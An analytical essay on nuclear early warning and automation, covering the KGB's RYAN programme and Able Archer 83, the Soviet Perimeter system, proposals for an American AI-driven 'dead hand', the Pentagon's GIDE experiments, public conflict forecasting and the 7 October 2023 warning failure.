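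Gordievsky described only the KGB's London station, and the dated examples from there come from four months after Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise that made RYAN famous. Soviet and East German documents confirm the instructions and the reports sent every two weeks, but not what officers in London privately believed.

### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly headquarters exercise in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres for which the United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence. The 1983 exercise used a new message format and simulated moving forces from normal readiness through every stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

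RYAN was almost certain to pick up NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983. The February directive had listed NATO's nuclear consultations as a probable stage of preparation for an attack, and had warned that an attack might be disguised as manoeuvres. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe about an alert at American bases. According to Gordievsky, there was no such alert, and the telegrams implied that one possible explanation for it was the countdown to a first strike.

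The Soviet armed forces also reacted, making more than 36 intelligence flights by the advisory board's count. Air units suspended other flying from 4 to 10 November, helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces went to 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. The board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried and that at least some forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It rejected a May 1984 US intelligence estimate that had treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda. Kaplan (2021), writing about newly released State Department documents, argues that the two countries came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

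*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) used Eastern bloc archives to argue the opposite, finding that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. East German records support the first point. According to a Stasi report from the day Able Archer began, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had described RYAN as still under development, with no central decisions made. The KGB did not create a dedicated RYAN division until July 1984. This is consistent with the claim that the strength model was already running, because the model and the search for indicators were separate projects.

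The two sides also disagree about timing. According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, Miles places the alert in East Germany and Poland entirely before the exercise. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses a US Air Force report to correct an older account that had the exercise starting on 2 November, which would make the alert look like a direct response. By the board's dates, the suspension of flights began three days before the exercise and then overlapped with it. The board attributes this to Soviet commanders expecting Able Archer sometime between 3 and 11 November. American analysts at first saw nothing odd in the suspension because it coincided with a Soviet public holiday.

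In later interviews, Soviet officers described precautions more than panic. Viktor Yesin, who served in the missile forces, said his units went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. They knew it was an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike. Andrian Danilevich, a military strategist, remembered frightening moments in 1983 but said the General Staff did not feel an immediate threat. He thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. The National Security Archive, which published both interviews, considers the danger real but finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

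Soviet commanders, then, were probably guarding against an attack they thought unlikely. RYAN's role is less clear, because Jones could find no RYAN report from that November and no published document connects the alert to the computer's score.

The Soviet alert could still have become dangerous if NATO had matched it. According to The Conversation, Leonard Perroots, an American general, learned that Soviet forces had raised their readiness and chose not to respond. If he had pressed for a higher American alert, the KGB's officers would have had a real alert to report. The advisory board thought the officers in charge of the exercise had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them what such Soviet movements might mean.

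### From expectation to data to prediction

Gordievsky called RYAN a "vicious circle" of collection and assessment. Updating a probability can produce such a circle without anybody lying. Suppose analysts assume that each report is three times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if it is not. Ten independent reports then multiply the odds of an attack by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises a one-in-a-million chance to nearly 6%.

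But if officers would have sent the same ten reports anyway, because headquarters had asked for them, each report is equally likely in war and peace. The correct multiplier is then 1, and the chance is still one in a million. The mistake grows when headquarters sees the 6% estimate and understandably asks for more information, because the request produces more reports and the analysts multiply again.

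A quiet period does little to reassure analysts who expect the enemy to prepare in secret. An innocent explanation also does little unless somebody has the job of comparing it with the frightening one. In September 1987 the KGB was still compiling monthly RYAN reports, and its *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987) noted increased activity among NATO's leadership bodies. By then the report did at least explain that these bodies were discussing the consequences of eliminating nuclear missiles.

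The advisory board proposed that American intelligence analysts write out each serious explanation of the evidence, estimate its probability, and describe the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. American intelligence had made the opposite error. Its analysts decided in 1984 that Soviet fear was propaganda, and then explained away the evidence that it was real.

### What better data and testing could fix

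A later system could avoid some of RYAN's faults. Software that records the source of each item could identify a newspaper story and count it only once if two stations send it. The KGB had little experience of this kind of warning and struggled to find qualified staff. Its computing was also weak. In 1984 Shapkin told the East Germans that, in Soviet experience, projects without properly integrated software might never be used. The Soviet leadership was unusually frail too, and three general secretaries died in under two and a half years.

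Testing RYAN's indicators would have helped more than faster computers. NATO held Able Archer every year, so the KGB could have counted how often each indicator appeared during earlier exercises and in ordinary months, then dropped or discounted those that appeared every autumn. Modern conflict forecasters can run such checks against records of past wars. But no nuclear power has suffered a surprise nuclear attack, so for that event they can measure only how often a sign appears when no attack follows.

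The strength model assumed that a falling Soviet score meant an American attack was more likely. More data would not have fixed that assumption, and Andropov himself had doubts about it. In 1981 he told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union into checkmate without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. A falling Soviet score fit that explanation just as well as it fit a coming attack.

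## Perimeter and the automation of nuclear retaliation

While the KGB tried to get days of warning of an attack, Soviet engineers were building Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. The system made warning less important because it would let the Soviet Union retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders and cut their communications. Perimeter's designers planned a version that could have launched the missiles without a further human decision, but the best available evidence suggests that Soviet leaders rejected it.

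According to Podvig, a Soviet commission recommended in the late 1960s that the country absorb an American attack and then retaliate. Only a few missiles had to survive for this to work. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The weak point was that an attack could kill the few people entitled to order a launch. The United States had the same problem and gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders, who were used to centralised control, found this unacceptable and automated retaliation instead.

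### From activation to launch

Much of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, adds the conditions for a launch. Together they give this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the supreme commander authorises retaliation in advance. The General Staff activates a radio bunker near Moscow by sending it part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
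2. Detectors look for seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions on national territory.
3. Other equipment checks whether the bunker is still in contact with the leadership. If it is, the leaders keep the decision.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is lost, the bunker can issue a launch order with the complete codes.
5. A buried antenna sends the order to command rockets up to 600 miles away, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They take off and broadcast the order over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

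The fourth step is the least certain. Blair writes that a small team in the bunker only operates the equipment, carrying out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest is automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe a system that passes launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker, who then decides whether to fire thousands of warheads. Podvig says it is unknown how much autonomy the crew would have had.

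The designers' original plan left even less to the crew. Leaders who saw the first signs of an attack could have activated Perimeter and started a countdown. The command rockets would then have launched automatically unless somebody stopped the countdown in time. This would have put the leaders on the loop, able to cancel a launch while they were alive and in contact. According to the 2001 chapter, the Soviet Union rejected this plan partly because the countdown might prove impossible to stop.

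In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed switching on an automatic mode during a period of threat and telling the adversary they had done so. Podvig, citing Soviet documents, reports that the idea had too little support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way.

### What is documented and what still exists

The command rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter. According to Missilery.info, which draws on histories of Soviet design bureaus, the government decided to build them in August 1974, and they first flew in December 1979 and entered service in January 1985. During the tests, a command rocket in flight broadcast orders that launched ordinary missiles. American intelligence tracked a similar exercise in November 1984, in which a rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan. Observers saw two launches 40 minutes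 apart and nothing else unusual. Blair learned the purpose of the launches from his interviews.

The evidence for the sensors and the crew comes mostly from interviews. A 2009 article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), describes a network that measured ground movement, radiation and air pressure. Thompson relied on former Soviet officials and US Defense Department documents, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. One of his informants, Valery Yarynich, also wrote works that the 2001 chapter and Podvig's later paper cite, so the accounts support each other less than they seem to. Some writers claim that the designers considered the sensors but never included them.

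Writers also disagree about whether Perimeter is still in service. Missilery.info and a retired Russian colonel both say it went off duty in June 1995 under an arms control treaty. But Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* translates a November 2018 interview in which General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said Perimeter was "functioning, and it is even improved". Both claims could be true if only the original rockets were withdrawn, since Missilery.info says newer ones replaced them.

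There is good evidence that Russia still has command rockets. Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2016) identified those at Yurya, north-east of Moscow, as part of Perimeter. A new type, Sirena-M, apparently flew in June 2022, and the project found signs of its deployment at Yurya in a satellite image from that August. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2025* (2025) counts three launchers.

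None of this shows whether the sensors still work or who could activate the system. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026) believe that for an ordinary launch President Putin needs the agreement of either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff.

### Time to wait

The best argument for Perimeter is that it lets a leader wait when an alarm is doubtful. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's article, in which Yarynich and another Russian expert, Zheleznyakov, explain that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet side. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader could activate Perimeter instead of launching. If the alarm was false, no warheads would explode and no missiles would leave their silos, but if it was real, retaliation would follow even if he was dead.

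The threshold for acting on an alarm shows how this could work. A leader should launch only if his estimate of the probability of an attack exceeds F/(F + L), where F is the harm of a mistaken launch and L is the loss that a justified one averts. If he fears that a first strike would make retaliation impossible, and so puts F at only ten times L, the threshold is about 91%. If Perimeter makes retaliation so secure that L falls to a tenth of its former value, the threshold rises to about 99%.

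The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 also would not have met Perimeter's conditions for a launch, because none of them involved a nuclear explosion for its sensors to detect. The test data, faulty chip and sunlit clouds that caused them could still have frightened a leader into activating the system.

Other accidents might have met Perimeter's conditions, because they are not independent of each other. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow could set off the detectors and cut the leadership's communications at the same time, whether it came from an American attack, another country's missile or an accident with a Soviet weapon. Seismic and radiation sensors cannot show who was responsible. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single explosion, assuming it was accidental. An automatic system would have had to follow a rule written in advance for such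 cases.

Blair argued that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly increased in a crisis. Leaders would activate Perimeter only when they already feared war, so it would mainly be on when communications were under strain and nuclear forces were moving.

It is also unclear how much Perimeter encouraged Soviet commanders to wait. The explanation about hotheads comes from veterans speaking more than twenty years later, and it makes the system look good. Podvig finds that commanders were under little pressure to fire early because they planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. In the early 1980s, while Perimeter was being tested, they began preparing to retaliate during an attack, but still only after the first explosions.

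The secrecy does fit the veterans' account, since a system meant to calm Soviet leaders could do so in secret. Frightening the United States would have required publicity, but the Soviet Union never tried to explain to Washington how its nuclear command worked.

### An American dead hand

The best-known proposal for an American counterpart is Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They considered building forces that could absorb a first strike, attacking first on strategic warning, and placing missiles close to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure, but saw serious drawbacks in each.

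Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from a list the president had approved beforehand and order it. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) noted the resemblance to the Soviet system. Perimeter, however, waits until nuclear weapons have exploded and the leadership has stopped communicating, which protects it from false warnings. The American system would lack that protection because it could act while the missiles were still in the air and the president was still alive.

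O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons had made little difference. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it gives the president more time. A nuclear torpedo could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters, which is far inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but one the United States has lived with for decades.

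O'Brien's second objection was that the software would lack reliable data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned software that mastered the board game Go, while conceding that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. O'Brien pointed out that a Go player can always see where the pieces are. In a crisis, an adversary would feed false information to American sensors, and in a war it would destroy some of them. The software would be dangerous if it treated every lost signal as an attack, but it might miss a real attack if it ignored lost signals.

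He also listed cheaper ways to make sure that somebody could retaliate, including mobile command posts, sealed orders on submarines and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. This is his most persuasive point, because a government that fears a first strike will prevent retaliation can protect the people and weapons that would retaliate, without making the decision faster.

Lowther and McGiffin revised the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would work with advisers to choose a response to each possible attack. In manual mode, the software would detect an attack and show the president the closest matching choice. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch. This is close to the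 idea that Soviet leaders rejected in the 1980s.

The practice sessions are a good idea with or without the software, since Lowther and McGiffin report that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises. The safeguards are less convincing. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before data moved forward, and any disagreement would bring in a person. This protects against a mistake in one program, but algorithms that read the same false data can all make the same mistake. Lowther and McGiffin also support the existing practice of checking satellite warnings against radar, which is a stronger protection. But on Blair's timeline the radar check comes at least ten minutes after launch, and they argue for automation because some weapons might leave only six minutes.

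### Whether automated threats are more believable

Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to guarantee retaliation. In a study first published in 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could also use automation to get away with aggression. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. If a computer will fire automatically, the threat no longer depends on a leader's willingness to take that risk. Theorists compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

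They tested the idea with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. People control the launch in one version, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

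Members of the public read only one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order. For the second public experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They also used this milder wording for Parliament.

| Effect of automating the threat | UK public, September 2023 (800 people) | UK public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | UK Parliament, October 2024 (117 members) |
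|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% either way |
| Support for intervening | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a mistaken launch if NATO stays out | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The results only partly support the theory. The public found automated threats more believable, but in the second experiment this did not clearly make people more willing to back down. Members of Parliament were more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

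The first experiment also reveals a weakness in automated threats. Respondents thought automation made a launch about 12 points more likely if NATO intervened and about 13 points more likely if it did not, so backing down would have reduced the perceived risk no more than it did under an ordinary threat. A threat works by making it safer to comply than to defy it, and a machine that might fire in either case does this badly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could still encourage the other side to back down, and this may have been true of some respondents.

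The story also left out the hardest problem for a real government, which is proving that the machine exists. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that no state is likely to share its launch software with an enemy, and that a state could bluff to gain the benefits without the risk. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of the public supported intervening under either kind of threat.

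### AI in nuclear command in 2026

The American military's current use of AI in nuclear command is much more limited than these proposals. In their 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp describe nuclear operations as a low priority for the Pentagon's AI work and name one nuclear use on which it is making progress, cyber defence of the command networks that carry warnings and orders. Even this use could affect a launch decision. If the software misclassified normal traffic as an intrusion and disconnected a link, it could cut off a command post in a crisis, when its silence might look like the result of an attack.

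Specialists most strongly recommend using AI for early warning. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire argues that AI "has to be throughout" nuclear command and control, with large benefits for detection, but that only the president should decide whether to use the weapons. Lowther and McGiffin give the example of algorithms that identify whether a heat signature comes from a long-range missile. They also want their system to ensure that orders reach the forces, and software could help by looking for working routes through a damaged network.

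The Pentagon has used AI to plan operations in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp, but those operations were conventional. It is hard to establish how far similar tools have entered nuclear planning. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who spoke alongside McGuire, says how each country is bringing AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke in August 2026 mostly about what adversaries might do with AI. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports his warning that AI could improve their cyberattacks and speed up their targeting, leaving less time for decisions. He said commanders had to "protect the integrity of the information that underpins our decisions". This is a reason to use AI in cyber defence, but also to be cautious about using it to interpret warnings, since an adversary who corrupts the data could mislead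 the software.

### A human decision on machine-made evidence

A president can keep sole authority to launch and still depend on software for nearly everything he knows about an attack. He hears that missiles are coming, how many there are and how confident the warning teams are, but he does not see the infrared data himself. He then chooses from a list of options. In Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, software would also identify the option closest to his earlier preferences. He could reject it, but he would have only minutes to find a reason to do so.

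The two-sensor example from the first section shows how large the error could be. If its designers did not know about the sensors' shared fault, the software would report a 49% chance that a double alarm was real, when the true chance was about 8%. The president would still make the decision himself, but he would be using an estimate about six times the true probability.

Depp and Scharre warned in War on the Rocks in 2024 that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself. The 2022 American pledge to keep people in control covers actions critical to "informing" the president as well as executing his orders, but an officer who only passed on a machine's assessment might satisfy the pledge. It is hard to say how often officers would do so. Resnick Samotin (2026), introducing an experiment on automation bias, notes that evidence on how militaries interact with AI remains limited.

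Officers can check a warning more reliably when the evidence also reaches them by a second route. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's false missile counts with data that came directly from the sensors. That comparison would be much less useful if one AI system processed both. The crew in Perimeter's bunker would find it even harder to check a warning, because their instruments would show explosions and a lost connection to Moscow, and they would be unable to reach the people they would normally call for confirmation.

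## The US experiments in predicting an attack days ahead

In August 2020, General Glen VanHerck took command of NORAD and of US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. He wanted software that could warn of an attack days ahead. Within a year he had run three Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which brought together commanders, allied observers and software that searched sensor data for unusual activity.

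After the third experiment, VanHerck told reporters about "the ability to see days in advance". The KGB had wanted this kind of strategic warning from RYAN, though VanHerck's software used satellite pictures and radar returns instead of reports from officers abroad. The experiments showed that software could quickly find changes in such data and show them to many headquarters at once, but it is much less clear whether it could tell that an attack was coming.

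### How a full car park becomes an alert

VanHerck explained the method in a briefing reprinted in Military Online's *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). Software counts the cars in a car park at a place that matters to an adversary and learns the usual number. If the count passes a limit officers have set, they get an alert and can point another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, at the site. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who planned the first three experiments, gave Air Force Magazine the example of a bomber base where the number of vehicles had changed in the past 24 hours. A person would compare the alert with other intelligence and judge whether the bombers might be preparing for something.

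Almost all the data in the experiments came from existing sources, including satellites, radars, undersea sensors, intelligence reports and commercial imagery. Breaking Defense also lists social media. Much of this data had previously gone unused. VanHerck said about 98% of the raw data from the North Warning System's radars had not been analysed until his command applied a program called Pathfinder, which could process all of it.

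As with any alarm, a lower threshold catches more real threats but produces more false alerts. Suppose software monitors 1,000 car parks, the daily counts follow a bell curve, and an alert goes out when a count is three standard deviations above its average. Chance alone would produce about 1.35 alerts a day, or nearly 500 a year. A threshold of two standard deviations would produce about 23 a day. Real counts would be less regular, because a public holiday or a national exercise fills many car parks at once. An adversary who knew about the method could also move the cars.

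Hundreds of false alerts a year would be tolerable if each one led only to an unnecessary satellite picture. The earlier rule for acting on an alarm supports a low limit in that case, because taking an unnecessary picture does much less harm than missing a mobilisation. But VanHerck also wanted to use the warning to position forces, which is expensive and which the other side may notice.

### Eleven commands and a blocked canal

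The United States directs its forces through 11 combatant commands, seven responsible for regions and four for functions such as transport, special operations or nuclear forces. The table is based on two official releases from NORAD and USNORTHCOM, *U.S. Northern Command executes the second in a series* (2021) and *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*.

| Experiment | Commands | What happened |
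|---|---|---|
| GIDE 1, December 2020 | Northern Command and four others | A table-top exercise with AI alerts about an adversary's movements |
| GIDE 2, March 2021 | All 11 | A worldwide scenario with two strong adversaries, three decision aids (Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia) and a link to a live air-defence exercise |
| GIDE 3, July 2021 | All 11, with allies observing | Early warning, then a supply crisis, then software that proposed ways to deter or fight |

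In GIDE 3 the commands faced an unnamed adversary of comparable strength. The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) mentions the Panama Canal as an example of a challenged supply route, but gives few specifics because much of the experiment was classified. If the canal closed, ships and cargo bound for the Pacific would need another route, so a problem in one command's region would quickly affect several others. VanHerck said the shared software let the commanders discuss the effects, compare alternatives and assess the risk almost immediately.

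They could do this partly because the software had data on which forces were available. *Army Vantage Supports Global Information Dominance Experiment 3* (Christ, 2021) describes how an Army database supplied the location and readiness of units and equipment, so planners could check a course of action against what the Army had. Matchmaker, a program from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, proposed responses, and people chose among them.

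The canal scenario tested how quickly commanders could respond to a crisis the organisers had written, so it could not show whether software would have foreseen the closure. Involving all 11 commands was still an achievement, and possibly the most useful one. Strohmeyer said that commands had not previously worked together on a problem until they were in front of the defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In the experiments, they started from the same alerts at the same time.

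### What "days in advance" meant

VanHerck explained his phrase by saying that analysts had sometimes pored over intelligence for days before sharing it, and software could now do part of that work in seconds or minutes. Clearing that backlog can give analysts information days sooner, but it doesn't tell them what an adversary will do next. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) interpreted the phrase more ambitiously, to mean that the Pentagon might predict the future with some reliability.

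The evacuation of Afghan refugees in August 2021 was an example of the backlog. An operations centre had to stop every four hours so that staff could check that the numbers in different spreadsheets matched, according to a paper Strohmeyer co-wrote, which Air Force Magazine cites.

VanHerck's best-known example was also hypothetical. Russia had moved thousands of troops towards Ukraine in March 2021, and he asked Breaking Defense to suppose that software had given diplomats "three additional days of notification".

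The first three experiments mainly used historical data, according to Colonel David Morgan, who ran experimentation at Northern Command. For GIDE 3, the organisers gathered early signs from 120 days of world events. Replaying old data is a reasonable way to start, but the organisers already know which periods matter. To judge software that raises an alert before a known mobilisation, they also need to count its alerts in the months when nothing followed. Morgan said the fourth experiment, planned for early 2022, would apply the tools in real time.

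None of the official accounts gives a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or a count of missed events, though a classified evaluation may exist. In public, the claim of days of warning rests on the word of General VanHerck, who was asking the Pentagon to adopt the software. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* presents the claim in its headline as a finding. VanHerck also said he was not sure the experiments involved any new technology, since companies such as Amazon had worked this way for years.

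### From warning to targets

VanHerck had no authority to buy software for the whole military and wanted to hand the project over. In January 2023 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) relaunched the series with the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Dietlin, *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*, 2023). The office held four events that year. According to Nextgov's *DOD’s emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says* (2024), they helped produce a first working version of the Pentagon's network for sharing battle data among all services and allies.

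The purpose of the experiments had shifted by the time of GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, written after twelve events. It lists three aims for the series: cooperation among commands, finding and attacking targets across the services, and sharing data with allies. In the report, Central Command, which covers the Middle East, says that methods demonstrated in a GIDE event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. This figure measures how fast a force can attack and doesn't show how early anyone can foresee an attack. GAO also found that the Pentagon had not shared the lessons of the experiments widely and had no framework for measuring progress.

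The events also became more practical. For late 2025, organisers planned to keep an aircraft carrier group connected to American and allied networks as it crossed the areas of at least three commands, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Ultimate example of JADC2’*. Between the quarterly events, engineers worked on smaller integration problems in a spin-off called GIDE X, according to MeriTalk.

By 2026 the Pentagon had turned to software already in use in war. Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Maven Smart System had helped cut some targeting times in the Iran war from days to seconds. Maven is a targeting and command platform that grew out of one of VanHerck's partner projects. Stanley's statement does not mention GIDE, although the CDAO's *CJADC2* still describes GIDE as a quarterly series. In June the CDAO announced a network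 of AI agents that would recommend courses of action, and MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among its first uses. Other tools, such as Thunderforge, are now used to plan troop movements. The CDAO is now called the Super Intelligence Office, but its programmes remain in place, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

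### How a public forecast works

Unlike the Pentagon, academic researchers publish scores for the accuracy of their forecasts. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict months ahead. Its main input is the number of past deaths in each place each month, and the researchers add information on politics, the economy and neighbouring countries. They use statistical models to find patterns that preceded earlier violence. The system produces an expected number of deaths for each country and for each square of a grid, with squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator.

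VIEWS also invites other teams to compete. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), which the German foreign ministry helped fund, entrants had to forecast deaths three to fourteen months ahead in conflicts involving at least one government. They gave a range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a single number, so they could express a small chance of a month with very many deaths.

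One of the scores for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to x deaths or fewer, y is the number who died, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For example, a country might have a 10% chance of a war that would kill 100 people next month and a 90% chance of no deaths. A forecaster who gives exactly those odds scores 1 if there is no war and 81 if there is, for an average of 9. A forecaster who always predicts peace scores 0 or 100, for an average of 10.

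The better forecast therefore gets a better score, but only by a tenth. If the chance of war is p, a forecast of p averages 100 × p × (1 − p) and a forecast of zero averages 100 × p, so the advantage shrinks as p does. At 1%, the averages are 0.99 and 1. The chance of a new war is usually in that range, so a forecaster could be very good at predicting new wars without it showing in an average over all countries.

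Continuing wars are easier to predict. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, on an earlier VIEWS contest, reports that conflicts recur and cluster so strongly that models based on past and nearby violence do particularly well, even with very few other inputs. One benchmark in the later challenge does little more than reuse a place's recent history. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, beat that benchmark on two of three scores and did worse on the third.

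A hypothetical example shows how this can make a forecast look better than it is. In one month, 30 of 170 countries are at war. By the next month, two of those wars have stopped and two have started in other countries. A forecaster who predicted no change is right about 166 of the 170 countries, almost 98%, and identifies 28 of the 30 at war in the second month. But the forecaster misses both new wars, the only ones a government would have needed the forecast for.

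Forecasts can get the location of violence wrong even where war is already under way. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid cells, but only seven cells reached that level, so at least 12 of the 19 were false alarms. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such cells. The VIEWS forecast looked much like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. The example covers one border over six months, and the researchers who chose it were recommending a rival method, but a model that learns mainly from past violence would be expected to produce this kind of forecast.

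Military software has an advantage over VIEWS because satellites can show troops and fuel arriving before anyone has died. But it has fewer cases to learn from. VIEWS can train on decades of fighting in many countries, while a great power has launched a surprise attack on the United States only once in the past century, at Pearl Harbor.

### 7 October 2023

Israel had much better information about Hamas than any forecasting system has about most wars. On 7 October 2023, thousands of gunmen crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, published summaries of their own inquiries in early 2025. Both describe a failure to interpret intelligence Israel had already collected.

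Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a large ground assault, known as Jericho Wall. Shin Bet received versions of it in 2018 and 2022 but did not turn it into a scenario for its officers to check new intelligence against. Army intelligence thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. The army's inquiry traced this judgment to a years-long belief that Hamas had been deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza, and that the worst attack Israel needed to prepare for was therefore a raid at a few points on the border.

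More signs appeared the night before the attack. Hamas members switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. The army and Shin Bet said in 2024 that such cards had also been activated at earlier events. Senior officers consulted in the early hours. They found innocent explanations for the signs and wanted to avoid exposing their sources. Shin Bet sent south a small team suited to countering a raid. The assault began at about half past six.

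An alert of the kind VanHerck described would probably have gone off that night, but it would also have gone off on the earlier occasions. Software trained on that record would have learned that the SIM cards were not a sign of anything significant. The missing step was to connect the cards with the plan and recognize them as what one would expect if Hamas were about to carry it out. A present-day language model might well have made that connection if somebody had given it both documents without also giving it years of assessments that Hamas was deterred.

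The officers also seem to have misjudged what to do with a small probability. They apparently asked whether an attack was likely, but under the threshold rule they should have reacted if the chance exceeded F/(F + L). If waking the garrison and launching a few helicopters would have done a thousandth of the harm of a successful assault, a 0.1% chance was enough. Besides using fuel and losing sleep, reacting meant risking intelligence sources and tiring troops who are woken for every false alarm, but it is hard to believe that the total harm was great enough to justify not reacting.

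In November 2025, an independent panel of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and likewise concluded that the army had failed to give a warning despite having high-quality intelligence. Israel's analysts read threatening signs as harmless because they did not expect an attack, the reverse of the mistake RYAN's analysts had made when they expected one.

### Acting before the launch

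Israel could have responded to a warning by reinforcing a fence, but a government warned of a missile attack may prefer to destroy the missiles on the ground. The Pentagon calls action against missiles before they are fired "left of launch", because timelines run from left to right. The term covers cyberattacks and sabotage as well as air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the Army and Navy, who wanted cheaper ways to stop missiles than shooting them down. The magazine adds that such methods interfered with North Korean missile tests under President Obama.

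Five years later a government review made attacks on launchers part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and shelters. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability and that Russia and China would see it as one whatever the Americans called it.

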